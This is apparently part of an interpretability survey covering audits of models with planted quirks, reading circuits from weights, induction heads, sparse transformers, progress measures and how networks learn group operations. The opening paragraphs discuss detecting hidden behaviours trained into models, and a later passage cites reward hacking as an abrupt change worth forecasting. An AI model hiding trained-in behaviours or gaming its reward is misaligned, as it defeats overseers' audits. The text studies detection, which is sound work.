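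One comparison method gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know the form of the answer. It is a simple program that doesn't look inside any model and assumes only that the rule is a decision tree. It takes a vote among the trees that fit the ten decisions, and it scored 77.1%, higher than every interpretability tool except the two gradient methods. The comparison is imperfect because the program doesn't rely on a language model to form its hypothesis. Still, although the test's designers had kept the rule itself secret, knowing what kind of rule to look for helped almost as much as the plain gradients did.

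How a behaviour was trained into a model can matter as much as which tool is used to find it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models so that the quirk appeared about equally often within each group. They asked a second language model, trained to describe activations in words, what the quirk was. It was right 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) has since re-tested models from both this study and Pando, and also finds that the tools' success varies with how the models were trained.

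A good score on planted behaviours may therefore partly reflect traces left by the planting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results by comparing the model with a copy from before the planting, but many real models have no such copy.

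## Carrying over the reading of weights

The internal tools in those audits mostly analyse activations, so their findings depend on which inputs the auditor tries. Weight-based analysis derives what a component does from its weights, which stay the same for every input, including those nobody has thought to test. Nanda and colleagues read much of the modular addition algorithm this way, but they knew the rule and had only ten directions to inspect.

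### From weights to tables of tokens

A single weight means little by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made weights readable in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by multiplying all the matrices along a path that starts and ends at tokens. They worked mainly with one- and two-layer transformers without MLPs.

An attention head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q acts on the current position and the key matrix W_K on each position the head could attend to. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score, and the head turns its scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The value matrix W_V selects what to copy, and the output matrix W_O writes it into the residual stream. If W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding, a head in a one-layer model has two tables:

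QK table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier one. The OV table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

An invented head, for example, reduces each token to one query number, one key number and one value number. (Real heads often use 64 of each and add up the query-key products.) Its query weights are (0, 2, 0), its key weights are (3, 0, 0) and its value weights are (1, 0, 0).

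| Token | Embedding | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| in | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| at | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| that | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the text "keep that in", where "in" is the current token, the attention score for "keep" is 2 × 3 = 6, and the scores for "that" and "in" are zero. The attention weight on "keep" is therefore e⁶/(e⁶ + 1 + 1), or 99.5%. If the output weights and the unembedding turn a value of 1 into +2 for "mind" and +2 for "bay", the head raises the score of each by 1.99.

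An attention head's QK table does not involve the next token, and its OV table does not involve the current one. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also has to promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found this kind of mistake in real one-layer models by searching the tables for large entries.

An entry in these tables does not determine the head's effect by itself, because the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text. The tables are also enormous, with about 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database. They no longer found anything about the algorithm mysterious, but nobody could hold it all in their head.

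They therefore looked for ways to summarize a table, and used eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector of the OV table is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises their own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. The measure is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some token less likely to follow itself.

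### Induction heads, from two layers to forty

In a one-layer model, a head's score for an earlier token cannot depend on what came just before that token. With two layers it can, because the second layer reads what the first has written. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer model used this to build induction heads. Suppose the text is "Ada Lovelace met Babbage. Ada":

1. A first-layer head attends to the preceding token at every position and copies it. The position of "Lovelace" now also holds the information that "Ada" came before it.
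2. At the second "Ada", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys read the copied information, so the query matches the key at "Lovelace".
3. The head copies "Lovelace" and raises its score as the next token.

The table for the second step has to include the first-layer head's matrices, marked here with a prime:

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W′_O W′_V W_E

For the head to work as described, this table must match tokens with themselves and the OV table must copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of every induction head in the model. The check could have failed, because the researchers picked these heads by the size of their connection to the first layer, which does not determine the connection's sign. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike normal text, and the heads attended where the theory predicted.

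Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later reported that a software error had affected the diagram of how the heads connect. The original diagram showed the second layer relying on only one first-layer head. The corrected version showed more connections, and two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was still correct, but the model was more complicated than it had seemed.

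Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. MLPs made it too difficult to repeat the derivation from the weights, so they defined the heads by their behaviour. When the model reads a random sequence a second time, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's score. Every model with more than one layer had induction heads.

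They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
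| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mostly from ablating heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. A second experiment changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked.

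Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the large models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much. For these models they relied on examples and on the fact that the heads and in-context learning appeared together during training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when a sentence was repeated in another language. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that fitted the same made-up template as the current one. These examples make the larger claim plausible, but they cover only a few tasks. Olsson and colleagues also pointed out that large models have room for other circuits that combine several heads, which might form at the same time and account for more of the in-context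 learning.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the mechanism independently in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the first-layer head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens raised this to 75%. The description therefore still left out about a quarter of the induction head's contribution, even in the kind of model where researchers first derived it.

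The same behaviour can also come from a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 rely on position. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. A researcher who searched GPT-2's weights only for the two-layer mechanism would miss these heads. Induction heads are the best example of a toy finding that carried over, but only the behaviour did so reliably. Deriving it from the weights remained largely confined to small models without MLPs.

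### What gets in the way

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and nobody can multiply through them to get a fixed table, because each token's effect depends on the others. For example, a neuron that turns negative totals into zero outputs 3 if it receives 3 from one token alone, but zero if it also receives −5 from another. Many attention heads also read from MLPs or write to them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that tables like theirs could explain less than the remaining third of the parameters.

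Deeper models have many more paths. A head can copy what a head in an earlier layer has already copied, so each combination of heads in different layers is a possible path with its own table. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 attention heads, which form about 1.2 million such pairs and 630 million such triples. In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could ignore these chains of copying because removing them barely changed the loss, but they expected the chains to matter more in larger models.

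The tables are readable because they begin and end with tokens. The middle layers of a language model mostly deal with more abstract features, and the numbers in the residual stream don't help find them. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, changes all those numbers without changing any output. Neurons don't have this problem, since the nonlinear function applies to each one separately, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders find, and they trace circuits directly through neurons. With this approach, researchers wouldn't need to train a second network, but a sparse neuron can still be hard to describe.

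Even a researcher who had the right features would face interference weights. When features share dimensions because of superposition, multiplying the weights produces connections between unrelated features. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the weights from the first feature to the other two outputs are half as large as the weight to its own, but they have no effect when only the first feature is on. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one input at a time.

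That work used toy models, where the true connections are known. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, demonstrates an interference weight inside a trained transformer. It uses two measures: effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight affects the function the model computes, and helpfulness, which is the change in loss when that weight alone is ablated. Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size. Keeping the largest entries of a table, as Elhage and colleagues did, can therefore pick out connections that do nothing useful and miss ones that matter. Telling them apart requires measuring the model on data, which gives up part of the advantage of reading weights.

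### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then connect to only a few channels of the residual stream.

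They compared these sparse models with ordinary dense ones on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, with every deleted component fixed at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Ablating only the components in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the tasks depended on them.

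The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, a head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

The explanation of a second circuit correctly predicted mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested, one head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. A long enough nested list should therefore dilute the average until the model closes only one bracket. Long lists did cause this mistake in the full sparse model, and also in dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for the examples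 it came from.

Finding these circuits was still not reading weights in the strict sense, because the researchers chose a task first and used examples of it to find the relevant part of the model. To judge whether someone could do without the examples, they counted the connections into and out of each circuit's components, including those the circuit doesn't use. The circuit for closing strings had 41, and they were optimistic about that one. A circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string had 100, which they thought might be difficult. The bracket circuit had 283, plus another 1,217 from components that their description left out. They had chosen these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work.

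The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

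They have two ideas for getting around this. One is to scale sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3 and look for their circuits in larger models, which assumes that sparse and dense models learn similar circuits. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. In a small test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one was correct. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

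It's also unclear whether the sparse models use these circuits. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the models' own computation. The search rewards any small set of components that does well on the task, so it could find a shortcut that the whole model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that holding deleted components at their average values is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need something like causal scrubbing.

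### Testing individual weights

A study from July 2026 avoids the choice of task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text. Their automated procedure has four steps:

1. Set one MLP weight to zero and record where in the text the model's predictions change.
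2. Show the most affected places to a language model, which writes about 100 short programs that try to pick out such places. A program might select every position where the current word is "import" or "from".
3. Restore the weight only where a program applies. This has to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss. Restoring it only everywhere else must undo at most 25%. A program that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count.
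4. Repeat the scoring of the best program on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Most weights zero? | Nonzero weights that pass on one fresh sample | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | Yes | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | Yes | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | No | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | No | 5.0% | 0.4% |

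The last column is the most trustworthy, because the repeated samples eliminate weights that passed by luck. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the rates in its main results. The absolute rates depend on the method. Changing the language model that writes the programs moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, though the four models stayed in the same order.

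By this measure, sparse training makes weights more interpretable, but most of the nonzero ones still fail. Some probably fail because the programs can test only for nearby tokens and couldn't express a condition such as being inside an unclosed string. Even when a weight passes, its program gives only the inputs on which the weight matters, not what it computes there. For instance, the procedure described the nine weights feeding a neuron that detects numbers, and several of them respond to numbers with different counts of digits. That is more detail than "detects numbers", but a researcher would still have to work out what the neuron does with it.

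### Splitting the weights of ordinary models

The low score for Pythia-70M might mean only that single weights are the wrong units for a dense model. Parameter decomposition tries to find better units. Without changing the trained model, it writes the weights as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. Three such methods, APD, SPD and L3D, appeared in 2025.

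The difficulty is that a sum can be split in endless ways. A weight of 3, for example, could be the sum of 3, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and −5 together changes nothing, so a method that only tried removing all unnecessary components at once would accept this split. Removing the 5 alone changes the weight to −2, which shows that the split is a bad one. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes methods that require the model to keep working when any combination of the unnecessary components is removed.

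Goodfire argues that this requirement should also prevent feature splitting, in which a method breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Decomposition also applies to both attention layers and MLPs, whereas researchers have had trouble using a single activation-based method for the two. Goodfire cites earlier work that recovered induction heads as a demonstration, but in a transformer trained on a toy version of the induction task. Recovering a known mechanism is a sensible first test, but it leaves open how well the method works on a language model whose mechanisms nobody knows. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also question whether the components reflect the model's computation or the objective that the decomposition method optimizes.

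For now, reading weights works best in the first and last layers of a normally trained language model. Elhage and colleagues note that the last MLP's neurons affect the output scores linearly, so multiplying their output weights by the unembedding shows which tokens each neuron promotes. In the first layer, multiplying the embedding by the neurons' input weights shows which tokens excite each neuron. Researchers can also identify some copying and induction heads from their weight matrices. In the layers between, weights can suggest what a component does, but researchers need activations or ablations on real text to find out whether the model uses it that way.

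## Carrying over progress measures

Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm their modular addition network ended up with, so they could see it forming long before the test loss fell. A progress measure is a quantity that reveals this kind of change, moving steadily while performance on new inputs still looks flat. Nanda and colleagues took the term from a 2022 paper by Barak and others, and hoped such measures would help people understand and predict abrupt changes in larger models, such as the sudden appearance of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its behaviour is scored.

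### Restricted and excluded loss

Both main measures rewrite the network's scores as a sum of waves in a and b, delete some of the waves and recompute the loss. *Restricted loss* keeps only a constant and the waves for a + b at the five frequencies that the finished network uses. *Excluded loss* removes only those frequencies and is computed on just the training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing five should barely change the loss of a network that relies on memory but greatly increase the loss of one that relies on the Clock.

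In a made-up example, the correct answer to a training pair has a logit 20 higher than each of the 112 wrong answers. Part of this margin comes from memorization and the rest from the Clock algorithm. The loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−margin)).

| Stage | Lead from memory | Lead from the Clock | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 4.73 |
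| Middle | 10 | 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Late | 2 | 18 | 0.0000002 | 2.78 | 0.000002 |

The training loss is the same in every row, while the other two losses show the network changing its method.

To compute either measure, however, Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies, which they got from the finished network. These differ between runs, so computing the measures for a new run, even on the same task, requires first analysing its finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which requires knowing that Fourier transforms suit the task, but not which frequencies matter. This concentration rose sharply during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling, so it seems to have given less warning than the other two measures.

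Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the test loss would drop, because they had no theory of how much a measure must change first. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still typically derive progress measures from the mechanism they find in a trained model and then apply them to earlier points in training, and grokking is still the most complete demonstration of this approach.

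The main obstacle to carrying progress measures over to language models is that nobody has a full explanation of how these models work from which to derive a measure. Some researchers have instead built measures from a partly understood mechanism, or from a structure they had reason to expect. Others use generic quantities that they can compute for any network.

### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

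Induction heads are the obvious mechanism to try because researchers first worked them out in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of their 34 transformers during training and scored every head in each snapshot with the attention part of their repeated-sequence test.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, then stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the model's size. A value of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve.

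Predictions on individual words changed as one would expect. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This is good evidence that the heads and the ability are connected, but the heads give no advance warning because they appear at the same time as the ability. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of the large models, so it is less surprising that both appeared in the same window. They also suggested that a third change could produce both, such as the model learning to make its layers work together.

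Their experiment with mixed keys did test a prediction made in advance. If induction heads cause the jump, the change should allow the jump in one-layer models and make it happen earlier in deeper ones. Both predictions held. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped them predict the effect of changing the architecture, which is different from forecasting when an unmodified model will acquire an ability.

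*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same coincidence in small transformers on an artificial task, where attention to the correct example rose as the loss fell sharply. Removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output lowered the final accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, but those heads had helped reduce the loss earlier in training. A measure based on the final mechanism would miss that earlier contribution.

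Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) come closest to a forecast in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head's emergence. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long, though this prediction is for a model with nothing else to learn.

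### Attention that follows grammar

A researcher can also look for a structure that linguistics suggests. In trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT and measured this specialization by how well the attention weights alone recovered which word each word depends on, according to a standard grammatical annotation.

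The score jumped during a steep drop in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones jumped shortly afterwards. The internal structure appeared before the ability with all three random seeds, which is what one would want from a progress measure.

But they identified the jumps in hindsight. They defined a jump as the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply, measured by subtracting its rise over the previous few thousand steps from its rise over the next few thousand. For example, if the scores at steps 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 were 20, 22 and 60, the bend at step 20,000 would be 38 − 2 = 36, which nobody could calculate before step 25,000.

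They then tested whether the structure matters by adding a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention to related words | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
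| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalizing this kind of attention prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the ability depends on it. I think that is mostly right, although the penalty may also damage the model in other ways. Rewarding the attention did not improve grammar and made the model worse overall, so a higher score does not mean a more capable model. The score also did not correlate with performance across normally trained models with different seeds.

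When grammatical attention was suppressed, the loss began its rapid fall earlier, which suggested that grammatical attention competes with some other useful strategy. If so, suppressing it briefly at the start should help. The last row shows a test of this prediction. Brief suppression did help, but by a small margin that was no longer significant after longer training.

### Circuits across the Pythia checkpoints

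Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through ordinary pretraining in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the Pythia models, which each come with 154 checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens, and chose four simple tasks already studied in other models, including the "Mary" sentences that Sun and Toneva also used. For each checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored the heads in that circuit for the jobs that earlier work had identified, such as copying the right name to the end of the sentence.

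In most models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training. The name-copying heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before performance on the "Mary" task rose. Because these times were similar across sizes, one could guess from a small Pythia model when a larger one will learn such a task. But the guess can be wrong. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the 160-million model.

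In Pythia-160M, attention heads changed roles during training while performance on the tasks stayed stable. One head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour late in training just as a different head acquired it. A progress measure built around the original name-copying head would have shown the mechanism disappearing when it had only moved elsewhere in the model. Summing all the heads' scores didn't fully solve this, because the total for continuing sequences also declined while the ability that depends on it did not.

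Tigges and colleagues therefore also measured the steps of the algorithm on the "Mary" task. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected components by the effect of ablating everything that could influence that step. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models.

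This is the closest counterpart to restricted loss in a pretrained language model, and it relies on other researchers' earlier reverse-engineering of the task in GPT-2. It shows that an explanation of the final model can hold for most of pretraining, at least for easy tasks in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would behave differently.

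### The local learning coefficient

A generic measure avoids the need for a known mechanism. The best-developed one is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define through the number of ways the weights can change without hurting the loss:

1. Start from a setting of the weights where the loss is at a local minimum.
2. Consider all nearby settings whose loss is less than ε higher, and call the volume they fill V(ε).
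3. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the coefficient.

In a network with two weights and loss w₁² + w₂², the weight settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area and λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving ε shrinks the area by only about 16%. More changes to the weights are harmless in the second case, because if either weight is zero the other can take any value without raising the loss. Lau and colleagues treat a network with a lower λ as simpler.

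Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Researchers estimate it by randomly perturbing the weights around their trained values, averaging the rise in loss on n samples and multiplying by n/ln n. They have checked these estimates on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where λ is known from theory. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that stores up to six features in two dimensions. Going from five features arranged in a pentagon to six in a hexagon constrains three more parameters and raises λ from 7 to 8.5.

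Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They split training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for changes within each stage.

| Training steps | What the model was learning |
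|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stages were similar for other random seeds. The coefficient is calculated without any knowledge of induction heads, so it's impressive that it separates out the period when they form. But it only indicates that something changed. Hoogland and colleagues found out what changed by using scores for phrases and attention heads, many of them based on earlier work on the same kind of model. They also located the stage boundaries after training, from the complete curve. The earliest sign of the induction circuit appeared in the second stage, when its future heads began reading from and writing to the same part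 of the residual stream, before the outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. That sign came from a measure based on the mechanism, applied to heads whose later role was already known.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the generic measure to predict what an attention head does. They perturbed one head at a time and could also change the text on which they measured the loss. The coefficient followed similar curves over training for heads of the same type, and was lower for induction heads than for heads that memorize phrases. Two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head and looked at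 the predictions that suffered most, this head's examples involved more punctuation and special characters. This is a modest success based on a selection of examples, and the prediction concerns what a component does, not when an ability will appear.

The estimates need caution because the theory assumes a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training is unlikely to have reached. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the coefficients more than their values.

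### Following features through pretraining

Other generic methods try to describe what changed as well as when. One is the routing measure that Li and colleagues computed for OLMoE. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns a single dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once. This lets researchers see which features two checkpoints share and which belong to only one. The study compared Pythia checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's handling of grammar.

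Early features tended to detect particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, which is evidence that a language model, like the modular addition network, can reorganize internally while its test results stay flat. But no one has reverse-engineered the later features into an algorithm, so it's unclear whether the model was switching to a different method or refining the one it had. Replacing the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training. The dictionary also has to be trained on the later checkpoint, so in this form the method can't predict a feature before it appears.

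## Carrying over hypotheses drawn from a task's symmetry

A progress measure based on a mechanism requires someone to have guessed the mechanism first. For addition modulo 113, the task itself suggests a guess. Adding 1 to either input always raises the answer by 1, or takes it from 112 back to 0. A task has a symmetry when a change to its inputs always changes the answer in a predictable way like this, and symmetries suggest which coordinates a network might use.

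The Clock's sines and cosines are the natural coordinates for the task because they fit this symmetry. Adding 1 to n always rotates the point (cos(wn), sin(wn)) by the angle w, and shifting n never mixes waves of different frequencies.

But the coordinates don't determine how a network uses them. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles, then combine them in different ways. So in the standard example, symmetry predicted the representation but only narrowed down the mechanism.

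### The symmetries of a triangle

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks based on mathematical groups. The moves that leave an equilateral triangle looking the same form one such group. There are six: doing nothing, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, and reflecting it across one of three lines. They form a group because doing one move after another always amounts to one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. The order can matter, since rotating and then reflecting the triangle gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating it. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113, but the order of addition doesn't matter.

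A matrix representation of a group assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined move. This is unrelated to how a network represents a feature. For the triangle, one matrix representation assigns each move the 2×2 matrix that rotates or reflects the plane in the same way. Another, called the sign, assigns 1 to the rotations and to doing nothing, and −1 to the reflections. Matrix representations that cannot be split into smaller ones are the building blocks for a group, as waves are for modular addition. In modular addition, the matrix for n is a rotation by the angle wn, and its entries are the waves cos(wn) and ±sin(wn).

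These matrices can be used to score a candidate answer c for the combination of a and b. If c is right, multiplying the matrices for a, b and the move that undoes c gives the matrix for doing nothing, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal).

| Candidate c | Corners that c puts in the right place | Trace of the 2×2 matrix | Sign | Trace plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
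| Right answer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Off by a rotation | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Off by a reflection | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For modular addition the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's score apart from the factor of 2.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained to combine two elements, a and b, of any finite group represent each element as a matrix. The embedding looks up the matrices for a and b, the neurons multiply them, and the output weights compute the trace for each candidate answer. Their main test case was S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five items. The network had a single layer of 128 neurons.

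The evidence was similar to that for the Clock. Two matrix representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only the part of the scores they explained reduced the loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard's 4×4 matrix. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the 4×4 matrix of the combined rearrangement from the neurons' activations with negligible error. Removing this matrix from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing (about 4.8). They repeated a shorter version of the analysis on seven groups, two architectures and four random seeds, and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm. They said less about how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies matrices.

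Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six items, and came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For the triangle, doing nothing and one of the reflections both leave the top corner in place, so they form a subgroup. Each of its three cosets contains the two moves that take the top corner to a particular position.

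Here is how a neuron can use cosets to check whether two rearrangements of five items, one after the other, put item A in place 1. The first rearrangement moves A to some place p. The second moves whatever is in some place q to place 1. A therefore ends up in place 1 only if p and q are the same. The neuron adds one number that depends on p to another that depends on q:

| Place | Number added if p is this place | Number added if q is this place |
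|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when p equals q. The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell a negative sum from a zero sum. There are 25 pairs of an item and a place, and knowing which ones hold identifies the rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the one that best matched each neuron. Across 228 networks, more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

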